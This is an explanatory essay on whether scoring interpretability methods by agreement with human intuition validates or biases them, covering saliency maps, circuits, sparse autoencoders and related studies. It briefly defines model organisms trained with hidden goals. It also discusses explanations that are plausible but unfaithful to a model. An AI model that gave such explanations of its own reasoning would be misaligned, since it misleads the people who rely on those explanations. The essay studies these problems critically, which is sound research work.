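# Does agreement with human intuition validate an interpretability method or bias it?

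## How interpretability methods are scored against human reasoning

Interpretability is the study of how neural networks turn their inputs into outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, and training then sets millions or billions of internal numbers. Nobody writes down the resulting procedure, so interpretability researchers try to recover all or part of it from the finished network. Their methods produce explanations, which are often judged by whether they match what a person would have expected.

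Suppose a network is trained to classify chest X-rays as showing a tumour or not. At the hospital that supplied the training images, most patients with tumours went through one scanner, which prints a timestamp in the corner of the picture. Training could produce a network that responds to tumours or, just as easily, one that responds to the timestamp, since either cue gives the right answer on that hospital's images. The timestamp is what researchers call a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what people would judge by. This example is invented, but Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, count site-specific shortcuts among the reasons X-ray classifiers often do worse at a new hospital.

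Suppose a doctor receives the network's diagnosis with a saliency map, which overlays the X-ray with colour that is brightest over the pixels that supposedly mattered most. The brightest area covers the tumour, and the doctor approves because they would have looked there too.

The map is meant to show that those pixels contributed more to the network's output than the rest of the image did, but the doctor can confirm only that there is a tumour and that it matters for the diagnosis. If the network relied on the timestamp instead, and the mapping software tends to brighten any dense patch with a sharp edge, the doctor would see the same picture and still approve it. This is plausible, because *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which saliency maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program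 that only traces outlines. The doctor might also reject an accurate map of this network, because it would highlight the timestamp and look broken.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused properties of explanations. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's mechanism, the internal computation that turns an input into an output. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how closely it matches one that people gave. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge faithfulness, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because every explanation loses something by simplifying.

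Measuring faithfulness directly requires ground truth, the known correct explanation of a model, which no one has for a network trained on ordinary data. Researchers can create it with a planted mechanism, a computation or cue they put into a model to test whether methods find it. For example, they might add a timestamp to every tumour image, confirm that the trained network depends on it, and check which methods highlight it. A model deliberately trained to have a known flaw, such as a hidden goal, is called a model organism. These tests cover only what someone thought to plant, and they take much more work than comparing an explanation with a person's opinion.

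### Three kinds of method

Attribution methods score each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by its importance to the output. A saliency map shows these scores over an image or a text. Some attribution methods calculate gradients, which measure how steeply the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME and SHAP, two widely used alternatives, repeatedly alter parts of the input and estimate each part's contribution from how the output changes. The scores show which parts of the input mattered, but not what the network did with them.

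Circuit analysis looks inside the network for circuits, subsets of its components and connections that are each said to carry out one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a standard example. A language model that has read the sequence A B C A B tends to continue with C. In a small model, researchers traced this to two attention heads, components that move information between positions in a text. A "previous-token head" copies information about each token (a word or piece of a word) to the position after it, so the position of C carries a trace of B. When the model reaches the second B, an "induction head" picks out the position with that trace and raises the probability of C. Researchers checked this account by ablation, in which they replaced a component's signal with zero, an average or a value from another input and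 observed what changed.

Sparse autoencoders address a different difficulty. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so reading a network neuron by neuron gives muddled results. Researchers look instead for features, directions in the network's internal activity that they take to stand for one property each. (Pixels and words are "input features", a separate use of the term.) A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite the activity as a few active features out of a large dictionary. If *h* is the list of activity values at one point in the network, the autoencoder computes a longer list *z*, with one entry per feature, and rebuilds an approximation *ĥ* from it. In the standard version, training minimises

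‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in *z*, which pushes most of them to zero, and the researcher sets its weight λ. No person supplies the features in advance, whereas a probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the same internal activity to detect a property they have already labelled, such as whether a statement is true.

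### Where human expectation enters the score

For images, the usual route is a region that a person has drawn. Divide the X-ray into 100 squares, and say the radiologist's outline of the tumour covers 12 of them. The researcher keeps the 10 brightest squares of the saliency map, and 6 of those fall inside the outline. Intersection over union divides the squares that both mark by the squares that at least one marks:

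6 / (12 + 10 − 6) = 6 / 16 = 0.375

The pointing game uses only a map's brightest point and counts a hit if that point lies inside the outline. The same map that scored 0.375 therefore gets a full hit if its brightest square is one of the six. A method with 23 hits on 40 images has a hit rate of 0.575.

Both calculations use only a map and an outline, so a quite different network that produced the same map would get the same score.

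Chapagai and colleagues compared two networks with radiologists. They trained the networks on X-rays from one American hospital and drew saliency maps with Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method. They then measured the hit rate, which is how often a map's brightest point fell inside the reference region. On 520 findings in images from Stanford, the hit rate was 57.5% for one network and 38.1% for the other, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single point. The maps may misrepresent the networks, or the networks may respond to parts of the image that a radiologist would not choose, and the hit rate is not enough to determine which explanation is right.

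They also tested whether verdicts with plausible maps were more likely to be correct. For every finding that a network flagged, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest region. They then calculated how often a correct flag outscored a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The better-localising network scored 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 at two hospitals in Hanoi. A plausible map gave clear information about whether the verdict was right only in Hanoi, and there the network's own confidence did better, at 0.685. The measure is coarse, since a map that highlights a shortcut within the chest would still score well. It also concerns whether the verdict is correct, not whether the map is faithful. Still, it is a fair test of whether a plausible map gives doctors the sign of a correct verdict that they would hope for.

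For text, annotators mark the words that justify a label, and researchers score a method by how much its top-ranked words overlap with the marked ones. In a hostile film review, people will mark "dull" and "overlong". If the classifier had instead learned that a certain actor's films get bad reviews, a faithful method would pick out the actor's name and score lower. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), a critique of this practice in explainable AI (XAI), describes such image and text scores as stand-ins for a more direct measure, people's ratings of how reasonable an explanation seems. Ratings cost more to collect, so the computed scores are more common.

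Human expectations enter the scoring of sparse autoencoders through the labels given to features. The autoencoder produces unnamed directions, and a person, or more often a language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and writes a short label, such as "mentions of legal contracts". The automated interpretability score measures how well that label predicts when the feature is active. A feature scores well if ordinary language can briefly describe what activates it. The definition of "feature" can impose the same restriction. Barez and colleagues use the word for a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept, though they grant that networks may also have concepts for which people lack the vocabulary. They also warn that a coherent label does not establish that the network uses the feature in its later computation.

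Developers of automatic circuit-finding programs score them against circuits that analysts worked out by hand. The analysts identify which components carry out some behaviour, such as a small language model completing "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The developers then count how many of those components a program recovers and how many others it adds. This reference is better supported than a radiologist's outline, because the analysts tested their circuit by ablation. But it includes only the components they looked for and could make sense of, so a program can lose marks for finding another component that contributes to the behaviour.

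### How common the practice is

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that each introduced an explanation method, published at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. They sorted the evaluations by twelve properties, calling faithfulness "correctness" and plausibility "coherence". Of these papers, 181 evaluated their method quantitatively. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* reports that 68 of the 181 (37.6%) evaluated plausibility, more than any other property.

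That figure probably understates how many papers relied on human judgment. About one in three of the 312 papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that looked reasonable to the method's own inventors. Adding those to the 68 gives a rough count of somewhat over half the papers relying at least partly on whether explanations looked right to people. The review stops at 2020, before most of the work on circuits and sparse autoencoders in language models.

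People who use these methods face the same choice, because the methods contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study, they showed 25 participants pairs of explanations for a network that predicted whether a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending, and asked which explanation they would rely on. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* counts eight of them (32%) as choosing by plausibility. The sample was small, and 13 of the 25 were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, so the result suggests that people also choose by plausibility outside published benchmarks, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how many do.

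Researchers have not agreed on a better way to score the newer methods. Barez and colleagues find that researchers still often validate interpretability methods by "intuitive plausibility", and that there is a gap between the attention papers give to making outputs understandable and the attention they give to faithfulness. Different families of method also use measures that are not comparable: reconstruction error for sparse autoencoders, and recovery of the model's behaviour for circuits. The survey proposes judging every method on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness (do the importance scores match the effects of real interventions?), completeness (how much of the behaviour does the explanation cover?), stability across random seeds and rewordings, causal validity (are the named components necessary and sufficient for the behaviour?) and human interpretability. The main test of human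 interpretability is whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately with the explanation than without it, so an explanation that surprises them can pass. This is still a proposal, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that running all five tests takes substantial resources.

Researchers disagree about what a high agreement score is evidence of. Some think agreement validates a method, because if an explanation of a competent network matches the reasoning of competent people, the method has most likely found something real. Others think agreement biases the field, because selecting for it rewards methods that give familiar explanations and discards those that expose shortcuts or mechanisms nobody had thought of. A third group would set human opinion aside and run experiments, changing the parts of the network that an explanation names and checking whether the output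 changes as predicted. A fourth would judge a method by whether it helps someone predict, repair or monitor a model. The four views differ most over networks that work in ways no person would have proposed, for which a faithful explanation would score badly on agreement.

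## The case that agreement with people is evidence for a method

### Explanations are for people

An explanation that nobody can relate to anything they know has failed, even if it describes the network accurately. Suppose a method correctly reported that a tumour classifier's output depended on 40,000 pixels, in proportions given by a very long equation. This would not help a doctor decide whether to trust the diagnosis. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) argue in *XALIGN*, against much of their own field, that an explanation can be faithful to a flawed model, or stable but uninformative, and still be of little use to its reader. They want researchers to assess human alignment, the extent to which people agree with the reasons given for a prediction, alongside the technical measures.

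Kathirgamanathan and colleagues draw on two older works. In the first, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted evaluations by who takes part in them. Application-grounded evaluation gives explanations to experts doing the real task, such as radiologists reading scans. Human-grounded evaluation uses ordinary people and a simpler task, and functionally-grounded evaluation replaces people with a computed measure. In the second, Tim Miller describes the explanations people give each other as contrastive, selective and social. A patient who asks why the doctor diagnosed a tumour may want to know why it was a tumour rather than a scar. The patient expects an answer to that question that gives one or two causes in terms they can follow, which a complete account of a network's arithmetic would not provide.

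The argument is a good reason to require that people understand explanations, but they can understand an explanation without agreeing with it. A doctor, for example, can easily understand that a network relied on the timestamp. Human-grounded evaluation doesn't require agreement either, since one of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest is the prediction test described earlier, which a surprising explanation can pass.

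For the PASTA benchmark, described in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues had 24 participants rate explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers' decisions on 1,000 images. Participants rated separately whether an explanation matched how they would have explained the predicted class and whether it was easy to understand. The researchers note that a map highlighting a dog to explain the label "cat" can be clear but implausible. The remaining questions covered trust, accessibility to people of any background, and how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the image. Each explanation received five ratings per question, for a total of about 633,000 ratings.

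Collecting ratings on this scale is expensive, so Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a program to predict them. A model that handles both images and text converts the picture and its heat map into a list of numbers, and a small network uses these to predict the most common rating. On the question about agreement, the best version's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the real ratings, compared with 0.84 for a single human rater. On ease of understanding, the figures were 0.25 and 0.72. The predictions are therefore much less reliable for understanding than for agreement, although understanding is the quality that the argument from usefulness supports.

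They also tried using predicted approval to steer an attribution method called RISE. RISE hides random parts of an image and favours the masks that leave the classifier confident in its label. The modified version weighted each mask by

λ × (predicted human rating) + (1 − λ) × (classifier's confidence)

With λ at 0 the explainer is ordinary RISE, and with λ at 1 only predicted approval counts. On an image labelled "home or hotel", raising λ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and reduced a computed measure of faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. On a second image the faithfulness measure hardly changed. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that at λ = 1 the maps began to "hallucinate" regions of interest, and they warn that such an explainer neglects the model's true behaviour. Two images are weak evidence, but the warning comes from researchers who built a benchmark of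 human approval, and they recommend reading their score alongside a measure of faithfulness.

A milder use of the score did not reduce faithfulness. When they used it to choose among existing methods for each image, average faithfulness was 0.063, compared with 0.058 for the methods taken together. They conclude that explanations can please people more without becoming less faithful. That may be right, but both figures are so close to zero that there was little faithfulness to lose.

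### Agreement is hard to get by accident

The usefulness argument doesn't address whether a plausible explanation is likely to be true. A defender of agreement can argue that it is, because broken methods tend to produce noise, which seldom resembles anything a person would draw. Suppose a bug makes a saliency method score pixels at random. If the radiologist's outline covers 12 of 100 squares, the brightest square will fall inside it about 12% of the time. Over 40 such images that is about five hits, so a method that gets 23 is almost certainly responding to something in the image or the network.

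PASTA may contain a real case of ratings exposing a fault. Kazmierczak and colleagues compared four sizes of the same family of image classifiers. As the classifiers grew, predicted ratings dropped for methods that build their maps from the network's internal activity, but not for methods that alter the image and observe the output. The maps for the larger classifiers had bright specks in the background, and the researchers suspect that these networks use a few background patches to store information. If so, the low ratings correctly reflected artefacts in the maps. But the specks would also be a partly accurate record of where the network is active, and the maps would have been rated lower because the specks were unexpected.

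How strongly agreement with people supports a method depends on how methods tend to fail. Agreement is strong evidence that a method isn't failing at random, but much weaker evidence that it isn't behaving like the edge detector described earlier, which would highlight the tumour for any network.

### Trying the instrument on something familiar

An interpretability method should recover what researchers already know before anyone believes its surprising findings. Laboratory scientists apply the same reasoning when they run a positive control, which checks that a test can detect a substance by trying it on a sample known to contain that substance. Similarly, if a new telescope produces a distorted image of the Moon, astronomers won't trust its image of a distant galaxy. A method's failure to recover known facts is strong evidence against it, while success is a reason to continue with it.

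The control works only if the researcher has independent knowledge of the object. For a tumour classifier, the researcher would need to know what the network uses, but a radiologist's outline shows only where the tumour is.

An experiment at MIT meets this condition, although the researchers ran it for a different purpose. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan added a small coloured square to the corner of images of handwritten digits. In one training set each digit had its own colour, so every 0 had a red square and every 1 had an orange one. In the second set the colours were random. Networks trained on the two sets both scored above 98% on test images that used the same colour for each digit as the first set. When the researchers randomised the test colours, the first network's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 46.1%, while the second's stayed at 98.1%. They therefore knew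 which network depended on the square without using a saliency map.

They then drew maps from simple gradients. For the network that had learned the digits, the brightest point fell on the digit in 69.9% of images and never on the square. For the network that had learned the colours, it fell on the digit in 4.8% of images and on the square in 93.7%. Gradients pass this control, at least in the easy case where the shortcut is well away from the object.

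For the colour-reading network, though, the correct map differed from what people would expect. A method that highlighted the digit for both networks would have had a higher agreement score but failed the control. The fall in accuracy was the evidence that gradients worked, so a positive control supports agreement scores only where researchers have already shown that the network uses the same cue as people.

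### Agreement as a test of the network

Bang and colleagues were in fact testing networks. Their measure, explanation alignment, averages the overlap and pointing-game scores described earlier over a whole dataset. A low average suggests that a network gets its answers from something other than the object. With this measure, nobody has to guess the shortcut in advance, whereas for an accuracy test someone has to think of randomising the colours.

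They tried it on a more natural shortcut using photographs of celebrities. They selected training images in which smiling went with black hair and not smiling with blond hair, by 100 to 1. A network trained on them to detect smiles was 93.6% accurate on test images with a similar bias, but only 66.2% on balanced ones. Its brightest point never fell on the mouth, while that of a network trained on balanced photographs fell there in 26.3% of images.

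Even the second figure looks low, and Bang and colleagues note that people can also recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes. In a further test they trained three networks in the same way on the balanced photographs. All were 92% or 93% accurate, but their maps differed:

| Network | Brightest point on the mouth | Brightest point on the nose |
|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% |
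| C | 39.0% | 29.8% |

If the reference were the mouth alone, network B would look as suspect as the one that had learned hair colour.

All of these readings assume that the saliency method is accurate. The assumption matters because scores varied with the method when Bang and colleagues tested 195 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Overlap scores ranged from 0 to 0.2 with simple gradients, and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM on the 150 networks that suited it. Scores also depended on the type of network, partly because gradients produce blocky maps for networks that process an image in patches. The researchers advise comparing networks only under the same saliency method. They acknowledge that such methods can mislead and hope that averaging over many images cancels occasional mistakes, though it would not cancel a mistake that the method makes every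 time.

A single agreement score cannot test the method and the network at once. We can attribute a low score to the network only if we already trust the method, and to the method only if we already believe that the network uses the cues people use. Choosing a method for its agreement with people also tends to make it less useful for testing networks. A laboratory that chose its saliency method this way would tend to end up with one that highlights mouths regardless of what the network uses, and that method would be poor at detecting a network that relies on hair.

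### Whether networks and people arrive at the same concepts

If capable networks tend to use human concepts, explanations in familiar terms would be more likely to be right, even before testing. A method that gave strange explanations would therefore need stronger evidence.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for expecting this. A representation here is the list of numbers a network computes for an input. The paper proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". It suggests three causes. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to find the best available solution. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which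 narrows the choice further.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations, *a* and *b*, belong together. Under suitable conditions, the best such network has representations *f* that satisfy

*f*(*a*) · *f*(*b*) = log [ P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*)) ] + constant

The left side is the similarity between the two representations. The right side measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one picture and one description, any two pictures would occur together as often as their descriptions, so a vision network and a language network would learn the same similarities. Real captions leave things out, so the proof does not apply directly to them. Colour results give the idea some support and link it to people. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the layout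 of colours that humans perceive, both from which colours appear together in images and from language models trained only on text.

To compare two networks, they used mutual nearest neighbours. Take a collection of captioned photographs. For each one, find the *k* photographs that the vision network represents as most similar and the *k* captions that the language network represents as most similar, then count how many items appear in both lists. The score is the average of

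(number of shared neighbours) / *k*

If *k* is 10 and two neighbours match, that photograph scores 0.2. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items. Representational similarity analysis, for example, correlates the two networks' distances between every pair of items.

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they leave open whether that is a lot. They also note that developers often set out to imitate human reasoning, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. They limit their argument to systems that are good at many tasks, because a system built for one task, such as a tumour classifier, may do best with shortcuts.

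Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) later narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that wide networks get higher scores on some measures even when their representations are unrelated, and that deep networks give researchers more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairs of images and captions, recorded the scores that arose by chance, and counted only the excess. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between agreement and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall arrangement. For mutual nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks' representations increasingly match in which things are neighbours, but not in how far apart things are.

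Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours match closely. The original test used only 1,024 captioned images, so the ten nearest neighbours of a car might include anything vaguely similar. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models that both handled images, or both handled text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 as the collection grew. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024. Koepke and colleagues had also found that agreement held steady when *k*, the number of neighbours compared, grew with the collection. On either account, vision and language models share broad categories but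 order the items within them differently. The dispute is over whether convergence requires the same order too.

These studies compare networks with one another. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) also brought in human judgments in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They analysed how 162 vision networks arranged 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each network's arrangement into 50 dimensions, each of which groups certain photographs together, and measured how often each dimension reappeared in other networks. Human raters then looked at the top photographs for 1,059 of the dimensions. The raters could find no common object, concept or look in 78% of the least shared dimensions, compared with 4% of the most shared.

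The shared dimensions were also slightly better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. They were correct 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the less shared half and 33% for guessing. This supports using human concepts as a first guess about what networks have in common. However, the dimensions specific to one network contributed just as much to how that network arranged the photographs. Mahner and colleagues also note that their networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful and that their photographs showed everyday objects, both of which make a match with human concepts more likely.

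Studies of language models also have mixed results. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes work by Du and colleagues on 4.7 million odd-one-out choices, some made by people and some by two AI models, among 1,854 objects. The dimensions behind the models' choices were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with those behind people's. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses ratings of meaning from language models and from people to explain how closely a listener's brain activity tracks a speaker's. The two sets of ratings explained this about equally well overall, but the dimensions of meaning responsible were organised differently.

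Similar judgements need not have similar causes. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using 1,367 AI-generated images that 25 people had rated for how natural they looked. They adapted six existing vision networks to predict the average ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at between 0.50 and 0.63, while noise in the ratings limited the highest achievable correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then examined whether networks that predicted the ratings similarly well also produced similar attribution maps.

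When the researchers retrained the same type of network ten times, its Grad-CAM maps were consistent, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. Grad-CAM maps from different types of network agreed only weakly to moderately, and maps made by masking patches of the image had correlations near zero, except between two closely related networks. One of these maps will probably look more sensible than the rest for a given image, but the networks' success at predicting people gives no reason to think that map is the accurate one.

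Some of this disagreement might come from the attribution methods. But Re Depaolini and Hasson also had evidence that involved no maps. People's ratings of authenticity had a correlation of 0.84 with their ratings of image quality, so a network could predict authenticity by detecting quality. After the researchers removed the part of the authenticity ratings that quality could explain, the two related networks predicted almost nothing about what remained. The other four still predicted a little, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.24. Before that, one of the two quality-detecting networks had matched the human ratings slightly better than two of the other four, at 0.56 against 0.50 and 0.51.

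## The case that scoring by agreement favours the wrong methods

If two networks can give similar answers for different reasons, so can a network and a person. The person's reasons are then a poor standard for judging explanations of the network. Some critics conclude only that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human opinion. Others would drop plausibility as a criterion altogether, because they think choosing methods by it does harm.

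### Marking without an answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg hold that anyone able to judge whether an explanation is faithful would not need the explanation, so one of their guidelines excludes human judgement from tests of faithfulness. For the same reason, nobody can write out a set of correct explanations for a method to learn from.

Another guideline excludes human gold labels, which are annotators' reference answers, such as the radiologist's outline or the marked words in a film review. These labels reflect what a model should do, but researchers need to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Suppose the X-ray network reports a tumour in a healthy patient because of the timestamp. The radiologist would have nothing to outline, so nobody could calculate an overlap score for the map.

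The score can also be unfair when the network's prediction is correct, as with the film classifier that relied on an actor's name. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) makes the same point about a network that identifies cats by the grass around them. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) traces the problem to the reference that explanations are scored against, which is prior knowledge independent of the model.

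The stakes are highest when somebody acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. An implausible one would at least make the judge hesitate. In a follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), they conclude that pursuing plausibility is "an ethical issue". Developers who reward a system for convincing people reward it just as much when its answer is wrong.

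Scoring by agreement has continued. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a benchmark in which annotators highlighted the text that justified their decisions, and treats the highlighted words as possible "ground-truth explanations". *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists alignment with human expectations as a desirable property, partly because it makes people more willing to accept explanations.

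Jacovi and Goldberg's argument shows that people cannot check faithfulness directly, but agreement could still be indirect evidence of it. A doctor can take a fever as a sign of infection without seeing the bacteria, even though some fevers have other causes. Whether agreement is a good sign of faithfulness depends on how often faithful methods produce it compared with unfaithful ones.

### A method that repeats expectations

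Suppose two methods each explain the same 1,000 predictions from a network, and each explanation is either right or wrong. The network used the cue people would expect for 900 predictions and something else, such as the timestamp, for the other 100. Method E (for "echo") ignores the network and always returns the explanation people expect. Method T (for "true") returns the true explanation 85% of the time, and its errors never match the explanation people expect.

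E agrees with people every time, so its agreement score is 1.00. T agrees with them only when the mechanism is familiar and T gets it right, so its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765.

| Score | Method E | Method T |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 1.00 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 predictions | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy on the 900 familiar ones | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy on the 100 unexpected ones | 0 | 0.85 |

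A laboratory that scored methods by agreement would choose E, which is useless for finding anything unexpected. A laboratory that knew the truth and scored by average accuracy would also choose E, because in this example E has the higher average whenever more than 85% of cases are familiar. Replacing human opinion with ground truth is therefore not enough when most test cases are familiar, and researchers would also need to report results on the unexpected cases separately. Changing the mix of cases would not correct scoring by agreement, because T's score is 0.85 times the familiar share and so is always lower than E's.

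Researchers can have good reasons for testing a method mostly on familiar cases. In *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022), researchers measured how closely the importance that a method gave to patterns in a text matched the importance that people gave them. They used spam filtering and clothing reviews because people are good at both tasks. They didn't trust human judgement on another task, where people had been only about 55% accurate. They also used only texts for which the classifier gave its answer a probability above 0.9, so that they wouldn't blame an explanation for an inaccurate model or an ambiguous text. These choices make the human judgements a more reliable reference, but they probably also remove many of the cases in which the network and people use different cues.

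The 90% figure is invented, and nobody knows the true share for ordinary networks. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. The researchers sorted explanations of several vision networks by whether their concepts were relevant to the behaviour. Plausible explanations were more common than implausible ones, but a significant proportion mixed relevant concepts with spurious ones. This suggests that many single decisions rest on both familiar and unfamiliar concepts, which the example leaves out. The evidence also depends on the explanations being accurate.

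Real methods can come close to E, even though nobody would knowingly build it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a text generator that learns from explanations written by people and then supplies reasons for another component's decisions. Those reasons would sound like a person's but might not be true of the model. The edge detector described earlier does something similar for images. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible but "questionably faithful". It also objects that evaluators often compare an explanation with a single human one when several would be valid. Accepting several would be fairer to faithful methods on familiar cases, but it wouldn't help on unexpected cases, where no annotator gave the true explanation.

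### How much one agreement should count

Bayes' rule gives the strength of agreement as evidence. Divide the probability of agreement if the method is faithful by its probability under some alternative, then multiply the earlier odds by the result. With the mixture of cases above, a perfectly faithful method would agree with people 90% of the time. Suppose a method that produces noise would agree by luck 10% of the time. Then:

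P(agree | faithful) / P(agree | noise) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9

P(agree | faithful) / P(agree | E) = 0.9 / 1.0 = 0.9

Agreement can rule out noise but not echo (E). A researcher who initially thought a method equally likely to be faithful or noise should, after one agreement, think it nine times as likely to be faithful as noise. If the two equally likely options were faithful and E, the same agreement should make the researcher lean slightly towards E. After ten agreements on unrelated cases, the ratio of faithful to E falls to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the odds are nearly 3 to 1 in favour of E.

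A single disagreement, by contrast, rules out E, because E never disagrees with people. A real echoing method would occasionally disagree with people, so a disagreement would be weaker evidence against it. But the same disagreement also favours noise over a faithful method by 9 to 1.

All of these ratios get worse when fewer of a network's mechanisms are familiar. If only half were familiar, scoring by agreement would favour a faithful method over noise by 5 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and would favour E over a faithful method by 2 to 1.

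### A bad method or an unusual network

As the smile detectors showed, a map that looks wrong may reflect a flaw in the network or in the method. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) credits Gilpin and colleagues with the same point. A researcher's prior beliefs mostly determine which flaw they suspect.

Suppose a developer has just written a new method and thinks it is equally likely to be faithful or noise. The first map disagrees with the radiologist. Beforehand, the chance that the method was faithful and the network did something unexpected was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the chance that the method was noise and missed the tumour was 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The developer should therefore be 0.45 / (0.05 + 0.45) = 90% sure that the method is broken.

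Now suppose the method had already passed other tests, and the developer was 95% sure it was faithful. The two figures become 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. Given the same map, the developer should now be about 68% confident that the network did something unexpected.

New methods start in the first position. A sensible developer who sees odd maps will assume a bug and keep changing the method until the maps look right. Some of those changes will fix real bugs, but others may only move the method towards E, and the agreement score will rise either way.

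In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Weina Jin, Xiaoxiao Li and Ghassan Hamarneh separate two ways of raising the score. Developers can keep the explanation method fixed and train the network to produce more plausible maps. The network may then learn to use the cues that people use and make fewer mistakes, but the method is no better. Or they can keep the network fixed and tune or replace the method, which changes the explanations but not the network's mistakes. Jin, Li and Hamarneh think plausibility appeals to people partly because they confuse the two cases.

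### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Jin, Li and Hamarneh recommend against using plausibility to evaluate or optimise explanation methods. Their main worry is what they call misleading explanations, which are plausible explanations of wrong outputs. When people explain themselves to each other, a good argument is usually a sign that the conclusion is true, but developers of explanation methods have done nothing to guarantee that a plausible explanation is a sign of a correct output. An earlier study by the same group, on two medical imaging tasks, found no statistically significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

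If explanations look plausible equally often for right and wrong answers, choosing methods with more plausible explanations also produces more misleading ones. Suppose a network makes 1,000 diagnoses and gets 100 wrong. If a method's maps look convincing half the time, whether or not the diagnosis is right, about 50 of the wrong diagnoses will come with convincing maps. If another method's maps look convincing 80% of the time, about 80 will.

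To check this on real methods, the researchers trained five networks to grade brain tumours from MRI scans. The networks differed only in their random starting values and were 89% accurate on average. Each was tested on 74 scans, giving 370 test cases. The researchers applied 16 attribution methods and measured plausibility by how much of each map's highlighting fell inside a human-drawn outline of the tumour. They counted an explanation as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the network's probability for the correct label by more than a set margin. Methods with higher average plausibility tended to have a higher percentage of misleading explanations, and the rank correlation was high.

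The definition makes this result likely, so it is less damaging than it sounds. If a method's maps become more plausible on every scan, more scans will exceed the margin, but the maps for correct diagnoses will also be more convincing. The 16 methods also differed in faithfulness. Jin, Li and Hamarneh saw the same tendency among five methods that were about equally faithful, but five were too few for a statistical test.

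The group's own evidence is mixed on the important question of whether plausibility is higher when the network is right. One study they cite found no difference, but in another, plausibility correlated at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability given to the correct label. A doctor could make some use of a correlation that size, but couldn't rely on it for a single patient.

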